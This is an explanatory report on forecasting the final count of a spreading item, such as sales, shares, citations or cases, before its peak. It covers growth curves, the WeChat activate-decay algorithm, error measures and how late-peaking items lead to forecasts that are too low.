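# Forecasting the final count of a spreading item before its peak

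## What is being forecast, and why does the peak matter?

Products, online posts, scientific papers and infectious diseases tend to spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until the spread nearly stops. Forecasting the final count means estimating, from the early part of the spread, how many purchases, shares, citations or cases there will be in total. Researchers in marketing, epidemiology, citation analysis and online sharing have all worked on this problem, largely without drawing on one another's work.

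In one of the older cases, the marketing scholar Frank Bass used three years of sales figures in 1966 to forecast that colour television sales would peak in 1968, at 6.7 million sets a year. The industry expected more and had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. Sales peaked in 1968, slightly below Bass's figure, and then dropped sharply, with what he called "substantial economic dislocation". *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* (Krishnan, Feng and Jain, 2023) quotes this account from Bass's own recollection decades later. One success recalled by the forecaster himself is poor evidence that such forecasts usually work, but the unused tube capacity shows why manufacturers would want them.

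In this report, the item is whatever spreads. Its rate is the number of new events in one period, such as sets sold in a year or cases in a week, and its final count is the total number of events once spreading has ended. Some items never quite stop spreading. A paper can collect citations for decades, and sales of a durable product often settle at a level below the peak. For these items, the final count means the count at a stated late date. The observation window is the early stretch of time for which the forecaster has data.

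In an invented example, people share a post 100 times on its first day, then 180, 300, 450, 520, 480, 350, 220, 120, 60 and 20 times on the following days, for a final count of 2,800. The peak is the largest daily rate over the post's whole life, here 520 shares (the peak height) on day five (the peak time). A forecaster with a three-day window has seen 580 shares, and the largest daily rate so far, the running maximum, is 300. The post is then peak-unknown, because its peak lies after the window. A seven-day window includes the peak, so the running maximum equals the peak height of 520 and the post is peak-known.

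These labels can only be assigned in hindsight. On day five nobody can tell that 520 is the peak, and a fall on day six is only a hint, since the rate may climb again. This happens in epidemics with a second wave, where the top of the first wave is the peak only if no later wave exceeds it.

### Late reports and unfinished processes

A fall in the latest figures may also be an artefact of reporting delays. Health agencies usually record cases by the date of first symptoms or diagnosis, but reports reach them days or weeks later, so the counts for the most recent days are incomplete. *Introduction to nowcasting*, a set of course materials, calls this an artificial dip, and a careless reader could mistake it for the decline after a peak.

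The current count can be too small because some events have happened but not yet been reported, or because the item is still spreading and more events may follow. Nowcasting estimates what recent figures will be once all reports are in, so it corrects only for late reporting.

It also has an easier task, because past delays are on record. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) describes the basic correction, which is to estimate the share of a week's eventual cases that has usually arrived after a given delay and divide the current count by that share. In the paper's data on dengue in Puerto Rico, only about 5% of a week's eventual cases had arrived within a week of diagnosis, so 50 early reports would suggest about 1,000 cases. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first report included roughly 70 to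 90% of the eventual cases. Revisions can also lower the count, when an agency removes cases or a clinic drops out of the data.

The problem exists outside medicine. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines a database of armed conflict that adds events to past weeks as news of them arrives. One exercise may cover both past and future. The American project behind *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) collects daily estimates of the mix of coronavirus variants from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it, and for simplicity labels them all nowcasts. Only the estimates for the last ten days are forecasts in this report's sense. A forecaster of a final count may need to correct the counts in the observation window first and then forecast beyond it.

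### Three growth curves

The usual way to forecast the final count is to fit a growth curve, a formula for the cumulative count over time, to the counts so far. The level at which the curve flattens, called the ceiling, is the forecast. In the formulas below, C is the cumulative count at time t, K is the ceiling, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The rate is the slope of C.

The logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838, is

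C = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ))), with rate = r C (1 − C/K).

Here r sets the speed of early growth and τ (tau) is the peak time. The rate is proportional to the product of the count so far, C, and the unfilled share of the ceiling, 1 − C/K. More buyers or cases produce more new ones, but growth slows as the unfilled share shrinks. Plotted against C, the product is a parabola that is zero at 0 and K and highest at K/2. The rate therefore peaks at rK/4, when half the final count has accrued, and then falls just as it rose. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, notes that this symmetry may be too rigid for some natural processes.

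Benjamin Gompertz published the idea behind the second curve in 1825, to describe how death rates rise with age. By the 1920s, according to Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, forecasters were applying it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. The formula is

C = K e^(−e^(−r(t − τ))), with rate = r C ln(K/C),

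where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is again the peak time. The difference from the logistic lies in when the braking starts. Under the logistic, growth relative to the current count hardly slows while the count is small. Under the Gompertz it shrinks by the same proportion in every period from the very beginning. The rate consequently peaks early, when C = K/e, or about 37% of the final count, and then declines more slowly than it rose. *Predictive Mathematical Models of the Short-Term and Long-Term Growth* gives the peak height as rK/e, which is larger than the logistic's rK/4 for the same K and r. The comparison is a formal one, because r does not measure quite the same thing in the two curves.

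Bass set out the third curve in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It covers first purchases only, and it assumes that people buy for two reasons:

rate = (p + q C/K)(K − C).

The first bracket is the likelihood that an eventual buyer who has not yet bought does so now. The second is the number of such people. In the first bracket, the constant p, called the coefficient of innovation, represents influences that do not depend on earlier buyers, such as advertising. The other term grows with the share of the market that has already bought, and q, the coefficient of imitation, sets its strength. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.41 for a room temperature control unit with a market of 16 million. A prospective customer's likelihood of buying in a given period is 10% at launch and about 30% once half the market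 has bought.

With time counted from launch, the cumulative curve is

C = K (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

The survey by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, gives its peak time as ln(q/p)/(p + q), and Krishnan, Feng and Jain give the peak height as K(p + q)²/(4q). The count at the peak follows from multiplying out the brackets:

rate = pK + (q − p)C − (q/K)C².

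This is again a parabola in C, with its top at C = K(1/2 − p/(2q)). For the temperature control unit, that is 38% of the market, or about 6 million units. Sales reach this peak 2.8 periods after launch, at about 2.5 million per period. If p is at least as large as q, sales are highest at launch and only decline afterwards. If p is zero, the Bass curve becomes the logistic, as *Product Adoption and Diffusion* notes, though it then needs a few initial buyers to start. Krishnan and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that about half the market has bought by the time sales peak. According to the formula, this rule works when p is small compared with q, but it is well off for the temperature control unit.

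### The same count at the peak, different totals

Suppose an item's rate peaks today, the forecaster somehow knows this, and 10,000 events have occurred so far. The forecast total then depends only on the share of events that the chosen curve places before the peak.

| Curve | Share of final count at the peak | Final count | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Bass, p = 0.01, q = 0.40 | 48.8% | 20,513 | 10,513 |
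| Bass, p = 0.10, q = 0.41 | 37.8% | 26,452 | 16,452 |
| Gompertz | 36.8% | 27,183 | 17,183 |

The highest total exceeds the lowest by 36%, even though the past and the timing of the peak are not in doubt. The Richards curve, which adds a shape parameter d to the logistic, is more flexible but doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the forecaster has to estimate d as well. Its peak comes when the count reaches a share 1/(1 + d)^(1/d) of the final total. That share is one half when d = 1, approaches 37% as d shrinks towards zero, and rises above one half when d is above 1.

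Data from beyond the peak help, since a symmetric decline points to the logistic and a slow one to the Gompertz. Before the peak, the forecaster does not know what share of the total has accrued, so there is no multiplier for turning the current count into a final one, and a ceiling fitted to rising data alone is hard to estimate precisely. The peak also matters in practice because a hospital has to find beds for the worst week, whatever the eventual total. *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Congdon, 2020) gives this as a reason to forecast the peak's height.

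### What turns an epidemic around

Unlike growth curves, which only describe a trajectory, the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model accounts for who infects whom. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and can pass it on, and the rest, who have recovered or died. In each period, βSI/N people become infected and γI stop being infectious, where β (beta) measures how readily the disease passes between people and γ (gamma) measures how quickly they recover. If γ is zero, nobody recovers, and the model reduces to a logistic curve whose ceiling is the whole population.

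The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024) explains that the basic number describes the start of an epidemic, while the effective reproduction number tracks transmission as it changes. In the SIR model, the effective number is the basic one multiplied by S/N, so it falls as susceptible people run out. It also falls if people avoid one another, which lowers β. The number of infected people grows while the effective number is above one and shrinks once it is below one. New infections peak around the time the effective number crosses one, or slightly before in the SIR model. The same reasoning applies to a post, which gains speed as long as each share prompts more than one other on average.

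Congdon points out that these more realistic models may rest on untested assumptions, such as that everyone in a population mixes at random, and that forecasters often fix some of the parameters in advance, which can make a forecast look more certain than it is.

### Measuring the error

The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. The textbook chapter *Error measures* warns that some statisticians subtract the other way round, so readers have to check which convention a study follows. Bias is the average signed error over many forecasts. Forecasts can have no bias and still be inaccurate, since errors of +50% and −50% average to zero.

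To compare items of very different size, forecasters divide each error by the actual final count. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, then drops the signs and takes the average:

MAPE = average of |forecast − actual| / actual.

This measure favors low forecasts. In the example above, a forecaster who assumes a logistic curve when the truth is a Gompertz forecasts 20,000 when the answer is 27,183, an error of 26%. The opposite mistake also misses by 7,183 events but scores 36%. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, since counts do not go below zero, but one that is too high has no such limit. *Error measures* illustrates the effect with a die, where forecasting the average roll of 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71% and forecasting 2 every time gives 52%. A method that understates every total can therefore beat an unbiased one on the MAPE, so the signed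 error should be reported with it.

A single-number forecast also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside such ranges. If 95% intervals contain only 90 outcomes out of 100, chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The width of the intervals matters too, because a forecaster can reach about 80% coverage by giving four absurdly wide intervals for every absurdly narrow one.

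Coverage also depends on which outcomes it is computed over. Chowell and colleagues compute coverage over the successive data points of a single series, such as the weekly cases of one epidemic. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, and a curve can track the weekly cases closely and still level off at the wrong final count. The final count of one epidemic gives only one hit or miss, so measuring the coverage of final-count forecasts takes many epidemics.

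## How much larger is the error when the peak has not been seen?

The most direct measurement comes from online sharing and shows a moderate difference. In *Predicting the Popularity of Information on Social Platforms without Underlying Network Structure* (2023), Wu, Yi and colleagues used two hours of data to forecast how often people would forward news articles on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. The forecasts missed by 27% on average when an article's peak fell within those two hours, and by 35% when it came later. They also tested their algorithm on Weibo, a Chinese service resembling Twitter, but compare errors by peak timing only for WeChat.

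### The articles and posts

The WeChat data come from a joint project with Tencent, which runs the platform. They contain more than 90,000 news articles and the time of each forward to a user's own timeline, a group chat or one other person between 2 and 8 June 2016. The Weibo data come from a competition and contain roughly 30,000 short posts with more than 17.8 million forwards. The researchers filtered both collections and split each by release time, using 75% of the items to fit the algorithm and 25% to test it.

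The final count is the number of forwards seven days after publication, but the WeChat record is only seven days long. The record contains at most three days of forwards for an article published on 6 June, and the paper does not explain what happened to such articles. If they stayed in the data, their recorded final counts are somewhat too low and a few late peaks may be missing.

Averaged over all articles, the forwarding rate peaks within 30 minutes of publication on WeChat and after about 200 seconds on Weibo. It then falls much more slowly than it rose. The decline roughly follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the time since publication cuts the rate by about the same factor. Individual articles can differ greatly from this average, and some on WeChat had yet to peak after two hours.

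### How the algorithm works

Wu and colleagues call their method the activate-decay algorithm. It starts from past items. The researchers set each item's publication as time zero, count its forwards in successive short periods, and average these counts over all items. They then describe the average curve as the product of a rising factor R and a falling factor F:

R(t) = 1/(1 + a t^(−g)) and F(t) = 1/(1 + b t^h).

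Here t is the time since publication, and a, b, g and h are positive constants that the researchers fit to the average curve. R rises from near zero towards one, while F falls from near one towards zero. Both have the form of the Hill equation of 1910, which biochemists use to describe how drugs bind to receptors. In an invented example with time in minutes, let a = 100, g = 2, b = 1/60 and h = 1. The product of R and F is then 0.18 after five minutes, peaks at 0.61 after 25 minutes, and falls to 0.49 after an hour and 0.09 after ten hours.

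To forecast a new item, the algorithm stretches this common shape to the item's own scale. It takes the running maximum, M, and predicts the rate in each later period as

predicted rate = s M R(t) F(t) + v.

The multiplier s is needed partly because the product of R and F never quite reaches one. The constant v is a small positive number of forwards that is the same for every period and item. To choose s and v, the researchers cut off the data for past items at the end of the chosen window, forecast the items' seven-day counts, and keep the values that give the lowest mean absolute percentage error. The forecast for the new item is the number of forwards already counted plus the predicted rates for the remaining periods up to day seven.

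Since only the count so far and M differ from one item to the next, the whole procedure reduces, for a given window, to

forecast = count so far + A M + B.

A is s times the sum of R(t)F(t) over the remaining periods, and B is v times the number of those periods. Suppose A is 15 and B is 200. An article with 3,000 forwards in its first two hours, 200 of them in its busiest period, gets a forecast of 3,000 + 15 × 200 + 200 = 6,200. The forecast is the same whether the busiest period was the first of the window or the last, so the algorithm does not use the clearest sign of whether the rate is still rising.

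B can be large even when v is small. After a two-hour window, 1,992 five-minute periods remain until day seven, so a v of only 0.1 forwards per period would add about 200 forwards to every forecast. Because of B, the predicted count also never levels off, unlike the growth curves described earlier, which have a ceiling. The formula gives a final count only because the researchers stop it at seven days.

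### The results

| Observation window | Result on WeChat | Peak-known | Peak-unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | Mean absolute percentage error | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 40 minutes | Share of articles with an error below 0.4 | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| 40 minutes | Approximate range of final counts | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

For an article that ends with 10,000 forwards, the two-hour figures mean an average miss of 2,700 if the peak is known and 3,500, or 30% more, if it is not. At 40 minutes, 29.3% of peak-known articles and 34.9% of peak-unknown ones had errors of at least 0.4. The paper gives no margins of error, and it shows the split of articles between the groups only for the two-hour window, in a small chart. But even if each group had just 1,000 articles, a gap as wide as the one at 40 minutes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

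Most of the error remains after the peak. Even if seeing the peak explained the entire difference at two hours, it would remove less than a quarter of the error on peak-unknown articles. The errors at shorter windows suggest the same. The median error for the WeChat articles was 37.8% after 20 minutes of data and 36.8% after 30 minutes, when one article in ten still had an error above 73.8%. The average curve peaks at around this time, so a large benefit from passing the peak might have made the error fall more steeply. This is only weak evidence, because the peaks of individual articles are spread over a much longer period.

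Wu and colleagues also compared their activate-decay algorithm with an older, simpler one from *Predicting the popularity of online content* (2008), which multiplies the early count by how much past items typically grew from that point. The activate-decay algorithm had the lower percentage error on both platforms. With two hours of data, it kept errors below 20% for articles with anywhere from almost no early forwards to about 10,000, while the simpler method did so only for articles with about 50 to 3,000.

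Part of this advantage may come from the choice of score. The researchers tuned s and v to minimise the percentage error, and they describe no such tuning for the simpler method. Their other score, the Theil inequality coefficient, is normally calculated from squared errors, so it gives most weight to the most popular items. (The printed formula appears to be a misprint, because it omits the actual counts from the numerator, so a forecast of zero for every item would get a perfect score.) The new algorithm also did better on this score on WeChat, but on Weibo it beat the simpler method only with periods of 120 seconds, not with periods of 30 or 60.

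The comparison covers 31,247 WeChat articles and 25,467 Weibo posts. The Weibo posts make up most of the collection, so they may include some that the researchers used for fitting. With only six fitted constants and thousands of items, any overlap would make the algorithm look only slightly more accurate than it is.

The length of the period determines what counts as a maximum. In very short periods, a handful of people forwarding an article at the same moment can set the running maximum. Longer periods smooth out such bursts but eventually also blur the rise and fall. This probably explains why accuracy improved as the periods lengthened and then stopped improving. The best length on Weibo was 120 seconds. For WeChat, the paper gives five minutes in the text but ten minutes in a caption. The choice of length can also move an article from one group to the other, since five-minute and ten-minute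 counts may peak at different times.

### What could produce the gap

The errors of 0.27 and 0.35 belong to different articles. A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would forecast the peak-unknown articles again using the true peak height instead of the running maximum. The paper's conclusion that finding the true peak would improve the forecasts is plausible, but the right height might not be enough. The algorithm applies the same timetable to every article, with the decline beginning within about half an hour, so its curve cannot fit an article that peaks after five hours, whatever height is used.

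Articles that peak late could be slow starters, or they could be surging a second time. Second surges seem to be uncommon, at least for popular posts from accounts with many followers. Zhou, Zhao and Lu (2015), in *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks*, found more than one peak in only 157 of 3,506 Weibo messages. They compared growth hour by hour, so they would have missed a rise and fall within the first few minutes. If WeChat is similar, most of the articles that peaked after two hours were slow starters, for which the average curve is a poor guide.

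The peak-unknown articles probably also had a larger share of their forwards still to come. Forwards inside the window are already counted, so the error comes only from the remaining ones, and a larger remaining share can produce a larger error. Suppose the algorithm's forecast of the remaining forwards was off by half for every article, before or after the peak. Its error would be 0.27 on articles with 54% of their forwards still to come, and 0.35 on articles with 70% to come. A difference of 16 percentage points in the remaining share could account for the whole gap, even if the algorithm forecast the remaining forwards equally well in both groups.

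For the same reason, percentage errors from studies with different targets are hard to compare. *On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!* (2024) forecasts only the growth after the window. As the window lengthened, the percentage error rose, although the error on a logarithmic scale tended to fall. The paper attributes the rise to dividing each miss by a smaller number, since less growth remained. Wu and colleagues divide by the full seven-day count, which does not shrink as the window grows.

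The two groups also differ in how popular their articles were. At 40 minutes, some peak-known articles reached 100,000 forwards, while the peak-unknown ones stopped at around 10,000. Wu and colleagues infer that knowing the peak widens the range of popularity their algorithm can forecast, but the most popular articles may simply tend to peak early. The difference could affect the comparison of errors, because small items are often harder to forecast in percentage terms. Zhou and colleagues, who forecast 48-hour counts from the first four hours, found their large errors mainly among messages with few forwards. The constant B in the activate-decay algorithm could have a similar effect, since an extra 200 forwards is 20% of an article that ends at 1,000 and 0.2% of one that ends at 100,000. Wu and colleagues do not compare articles with similar final counts, which would show how much of the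 gap in error remains.

Wu and colleagues split the errors by peak only for their own algorithm. Doing the same for the simpler method, which uses the early count and ignores the running maximum, would have helped test all of these explanations. If its errors were also about 30% larger on peak-unknown articles, the cause would lie in the articles; otherwise, the running maximum would be the more likely cause.

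### Sorting with hindsight

Nobody could have sorted the articles this way when the forecasts were due, because the labels depend on later growth, which is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. If two articles have identical counts for two hours, the algorithm gives both the same forecast. If a celebrity then forwards one and the other fades, the first goes into the peak-unknown group with a forecast that is too low, and the second goes into the peak-known group. Some of the difference in error between the groups therefore comes from luck after the window closed.

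*Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010) clearly shows this kind of selection. It forecast votes on Digg, a site that promoted popular stories to its front page. Some stories reached the front page even though the model had predicted from their early votes that they would not. These stories ended with far more votes than forecast, as one would expect of a group chosen because it did better than predicted.

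Forecasters can avoid the problem by sorting forecasts by what they know when they make them. *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* (2026) classifies each of 27 forecast dates as growth or decline according to whether the estimated effective reproduction number was above one. A simpler rule, based on whether smoothed cases were higher than a week before, gave the same answer for 23 of the 27. With such a split, a forecaster can judge how much to trust today's forecast. The WeChat split doesn't allow this, so a user of the activate-decay algorithm with two hours of data knows only that the average error is between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on the mix of articles.

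### Too high or too low?

Wu and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their sign. A running maximum below the peak height should lower the forecast, but the multiplier s could offset some of this. The researchers tuned s on past items that presumably included peak-unknown ones, which would raise s. They also tuned it to minimise a percentage error, which favours low forecasts and would lower s. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

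If the forecasts made without seeing the peak were mostly too low, the gap is larger than it looks. A forecast that is 35% too low has to be multiplied by 1.54 to reach the true count, while one that is 27% too high has to be divided by only 1.27.

Wu and colleagues name estimating the true peak as the most important problem for their future work. No later study of online sharing appears to have repeated their split, although several divide their results in other ways. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reports errors by window length and by how far ahead the forecast is. It found that forecasts of the final state can be more accurate than forecasts for 16 or 24 hours ahead, because many items stop spreading before then and their end is easy to predict. *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow* (2026) compares items by the shape of their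 rise and fall, but it predicts a property of the sharing network, not the final count.

Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later comparison in *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*. They re-ran forecasts of the 2007 equine influenza outbreak in Australia for four regions, at three, five and seven weeks after its detection. They forecast the final size, but formally scored accuracy only for daily cases and the geography of the spread. Six of the 12 forecasts overestimated future cases, substantially in the three made before the peak had formed and by less in the three made after it, where the model had fitted the peak poorly. The researchers suggest that the early forecasts showed what might have happened without the ban on moving horses, whose effect was not yet visible in the data.

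The direction of the error can also change as the peak approaches. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, while those made within a week before or after the peak tended to be too high.

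## Why does the highest rate so far give too low a forecast?

In simplified form, the activate-decay algorithm predicts the rest of an item's life by multiplying the running maximum by a standard curve, the typical rise and fall of past items scaled so that its highest point is one. Let N be the number of events so far, M the running maximum, P the peak height, and L the area under the standard curve from the end of the observation window onwards. If the item follows the standard curve, then

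forecast = N + M L, and true final count = N + P L.

Both contain the same N, so the whole error lies in the remainder, and the predicted remainder is M/P times the true one. As a share of the final count, the forecast is too low by

(1 − M/P) × (share of events still to come).

The running maximum cannot exceed the peak height, so this error never makes a forecast too high. It is zero for peak-known items.

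In an invented example, a post has 4,000 shares when the window closes. Its highest rate so far is 60 shares a minute, but its rate will later peak at 100. The remaining area is 200 peak-minutes, where one peak-minute is the number of shares the post gets in a minute at its peak rate. The forecast uses 60 as the peak rate and gives 4,000 + 60 × 200 = 16,000 shares, but the final count is 4,000 + 100 × 200 = 24,000. The forecast misses 40% of the remaining shares, which make up 83% of the total, so it is a third too low.

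A ratio of about 0.6 is plausible. According to *On the Dynamics of Social Media Popularity* (2014), half of the videos in a group of top YouTube videos got at least 31% of their views on their busiest day. The corresponding figure for the second-busiest day was 17%. If a window included the second-busiest day but not the busiest, the highest rate so far would typically be roughly half the peak rate.

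### One correction for every item

An obvious remedy is to multiply the predicted remainder by a factor above one, as the activate-decay algorithm's multiplier can do. A second invented post shows the difficulty with this. It has the same 4,000 shares and the same remaining area as the first, but its rate has already peaked at 100 a minute. Both posts will end at 24,000 shares.

| Factor | Forecast, peak-known post | Forecast, peak-unknown post | Mean absolute percentage error |
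|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 (correct) | 16,000 (33% too low) | 17% |
| 1.2 | 28,000 (17% too high) | 18,400 (23% too low) | 20% |
| 1.25 | 29,000 (21% too high) | 19,000 (21% too low) | 21% |
| 1.67 | 37,333 (56% too high) | 24,000 (correct) | 28% |

Multiplying the predicted remainders by 1.25 removes the bias across the two posts but leaves each forecast wrong by 21%. The average error size is smallest with no correction, because the factor is applied to a predicted remainder of 20,000 for the post that has peaked and 12,000 for the other. With these figures, a correction would lower the average error size only if more than 62.5% of posts had not yet peaked.

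Separate factors for the two groups would work better, but the forecaster doesn't know which group each post belongs to. Peak-unknown posts also need different factors from one another. A post whose running maximum is 90% of its peak height needs a factor of 1.11, and one at 20% needs a factor of 5.

The same difficulty arises in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, which multiplies the early count instead of the running maximum. On Digg, the factor from the first hour to day 30 was 5.92, with hours adjusted for how busy the site was. But about 11% of stories had already received most of their votes by the end of that hour. The researchers excluded such stories from their calculations, identifying them by comparing early counts with 30-day counts, which a forecaster would not yet have. They also found larger errors for content that keeps attracting attention for a long time.

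### Late peaks leave more to come

The calculation so far assumes that only the height is wrong. The standard curve's fixed timing adds a second error, because an item that has not peaked still has the rest of its rise and its whole decline ahead.

Suppose the first post in the example has 300 peak-minutes left, not 200. Its final count will be 4,000 + 100 × 300 = 34,000, so the forecast of 16,000 is 53% too low. Knowing the true peak height would raise the forecast to 24,000, which is still 29% too low. The two errors multiply, so the predicted remaining count is 60/100 × 200/300, or 40%, of the true one. The timing error can also raise the forecast, if an item peaks late and then falls much faster than the standard curve.

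Averaging past items makes the timetable worse. In *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) simulated outbreaks on an imaginary island that were identical except for their starting dates. Every outbreak peaked at more than 4,000 infections, but a date-by-date summary suggested a peak between 2,000 and 3,000. They found the same problem in forecasts of Danish hospital admissions. In one set of 500 simulations, 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their day.

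Juul and colleagues studied percentiles, but averages flatten peaks in the same way. An average of posts that peak at different times is lower and wider than the curve of a typical post, and scaling it to a height of one corrects its height but not its width. In an extreme case, one post gets 100 shares in its first hour and none later, and another gets all 100 in its second hour. Their average is flat for two hours. After one hour, a forecaster who uses this average predicts 200 shares for the early post, twice the true count, and none for the late one. A standard curve that is too wide can thus raise forecasts for items that have already peaked, while forecasts for late ones are still too low.

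### Why tuning to percentage error favours low forecasts

Choosing the correction factor to minimize the mean absolute percentage error tends to lower the forecast further. Suppose two posts each have 4,000 shares and a running maximum of 60 a minute. One has already peaked and will end at 16,000 shares, while the other will climb to 100 a minute and end at 24,000. The forecaster cannot tell them apart, so must give both the same forecast.

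| Forecast for both posts | Error if the total is 16,000 | Error if the total is 24,000 | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| 24,000 | 50% | 0% | 25% |

All three forecasts miss by 4,000 shares on average, and only 20,000 is unbiased. The percentage error is lowest for 16,000 because a miss of 8,000 shares is a larger percentage of a small total than of a large one. Forecasting 24,000 would be better only if the higher total had a probability above 60%.

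West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, gives the general rule for minimising the expected percentage error. The forecaster weights each possible outcome by its probability divided by its size, and takes the median of the reweighted distribution. For a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the ordinary median is e^m and the best forecast under percentage error is e^(m − v). In one of West's examples, v is 0.09, the median is 14 and the mean is 14.64, but the best forecast is only 12.80. Doubling the standard deviation of the logarithm would quadruple v and lower the best forecast to 9.8. The best forecast is therefore furthest below the median when the forecaster is least certain, which is usually early in an item's life. The effect is not limited to the lognormal. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian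 Forecasting* (2021) notes that this forecast never lies above the median and is sometimes much lower.

Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome favors high forecasts rather than low ones. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that the best forecast is then the median of the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its size. For the two posts above, 24,000 would be the better forecast, with an average error of 17%, against 25% for 16,000.

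### Late peakers are not a random sample

As with the WeChat articles, part of the difficulty may come from the kind of item that peaks late. Some of the most detailed evidence on such items is about "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that other researchers ignored for years before citing them heavily.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers. For each one, they drew a straight line from the citations in its year of publication to those in its busiest year, and scored how far the actual counts fell below that line. The scores formed a continuous range, with no clear cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so forecasters cannot solve the problem by excluding a few exceptional papers. The most extreme papers did differ in where their citations came from, with about 80% of the top 1,000 getting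 at least three quarters from other disciplines. One was a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, whose citations took off around 2002. Early citations from a paper's own field are a poor guide to how often other fields will cite it later.

After the peak, yearly citations generally fell quickly, whatever the paper's score. This suggests that moving the standard curve to a later date could correct much of the timing error for papers, if the forecaster knew which date to use.

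Late and early papers also differ in other ways. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares the 200 papers with the most delayed recognition and the 200 with the fastest, among 20,000 *Science* and *Nature* articles with at least 200 citations each. The fast group was concentrated in biology and chemistry, while the delayed group was spread across more fields. Patents cited 99 of the delayed papers and 70 of the fast ones. Many of the delayed papers had low citation totals for this collection and many of the fast ones had high totals, although some of the delayed papers may still have been gaining citations when the data ended in 2015. The late-peaking WeChat articles also ended with fewer forwards.

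Raising the forecast for every neglected paper would not help. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that, for papers with hardly any citations, the chance of a revival falls rapidly the longer the neglect has lasted. One exception, described in *Forsaking your own* (2025), is a 1980 article on delayed recognition by Eugene Garfield, a founder of citation analysis. It had 10 citations by 2004, and those 24 years of data gave no sign that it would gain 20 more in the four years to 2010.

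### Items that come back

Some online items peak, fade and return. Zhang, Zhao and Xu (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties in Meme Diffusion*, looked for items with two peaks in Google searches and Wikipedia page views, and found them in roughly 6 to 13% of cases, depending on whether they counted by day, week or month. They report that the later surge is usually larger, but this follows partly from their method, which finds the highest peak first and then searches only for an earlier one. For the items they selected, a forecaster who saw the first rise and fall would have wrongly concluded that the peak had passed. The gaps between surges roughly followed an exponential distribution, under which the time already waited does not help predict the remaining wait.

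On Facebook, the second surge was usually smaller. In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) followed widely shared images with text on them, counting all near-identical copies as one item. Of those that began spreading in 2014, 40% had more than one burst, and the first two bursts were about a month apart on average. About 15,000 people took part in the first burst of a returning image and about 8,900 in the second. For most such images, the highest rate in the first burst would already be the overall peak. A forecast from a standard curve with one rise and fall would still be too low, but only because it leaves out the later shares.

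The returning images also had larger and longer first bursts, averaging 15,547 shares over 9.3 days, compared with 6,128 shares over 6.9 days for images that did not return. Using only the first burst, Cheng and colleagues built a model that would rank a returning image above a non-returning one 89% of the time. It was much worse at predicting when an image would return. Some of what makes these items hard to forecast is therefore visible early, but the highest rate so far does not capture it.

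### Separating the item from the forecast

*Popularity Trajectories and Mixing Patterns of Urban Venues in Two European Cities* (Yeung, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a shared curve contributes to the error. The researchers grouped restaurants, shops and other places in London and Barcelona by how their likes on the app Foursquare rose and fell over up to five and a half years. They then forecast each venue's later popularity relative to the average venue. With one model for all venues, the mean squared error was 0.694 for late risers, which started slowly and became popular late, and 0.106 for steady venues. Training a separate model for each group reduced these errors to 0.304 and 0.075. This removed more than half of the late risers' error, but it was still about four times that of steady venues. The comparison overstates the benefit of separate models,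 because the researchers used each venue's whole history to assign it to a group.

A better test would forecast the same items from windows that end before and after their peaks. Wu and colleagues report errors for different window lengths, but their groups don't contain the same articles at each length, because articles move from the peak-unknown group to the peak-known group as the window grows. A longer window also improves the forecast for any item, so the test needs a comparison group of items that had already peaked in the shorter window.

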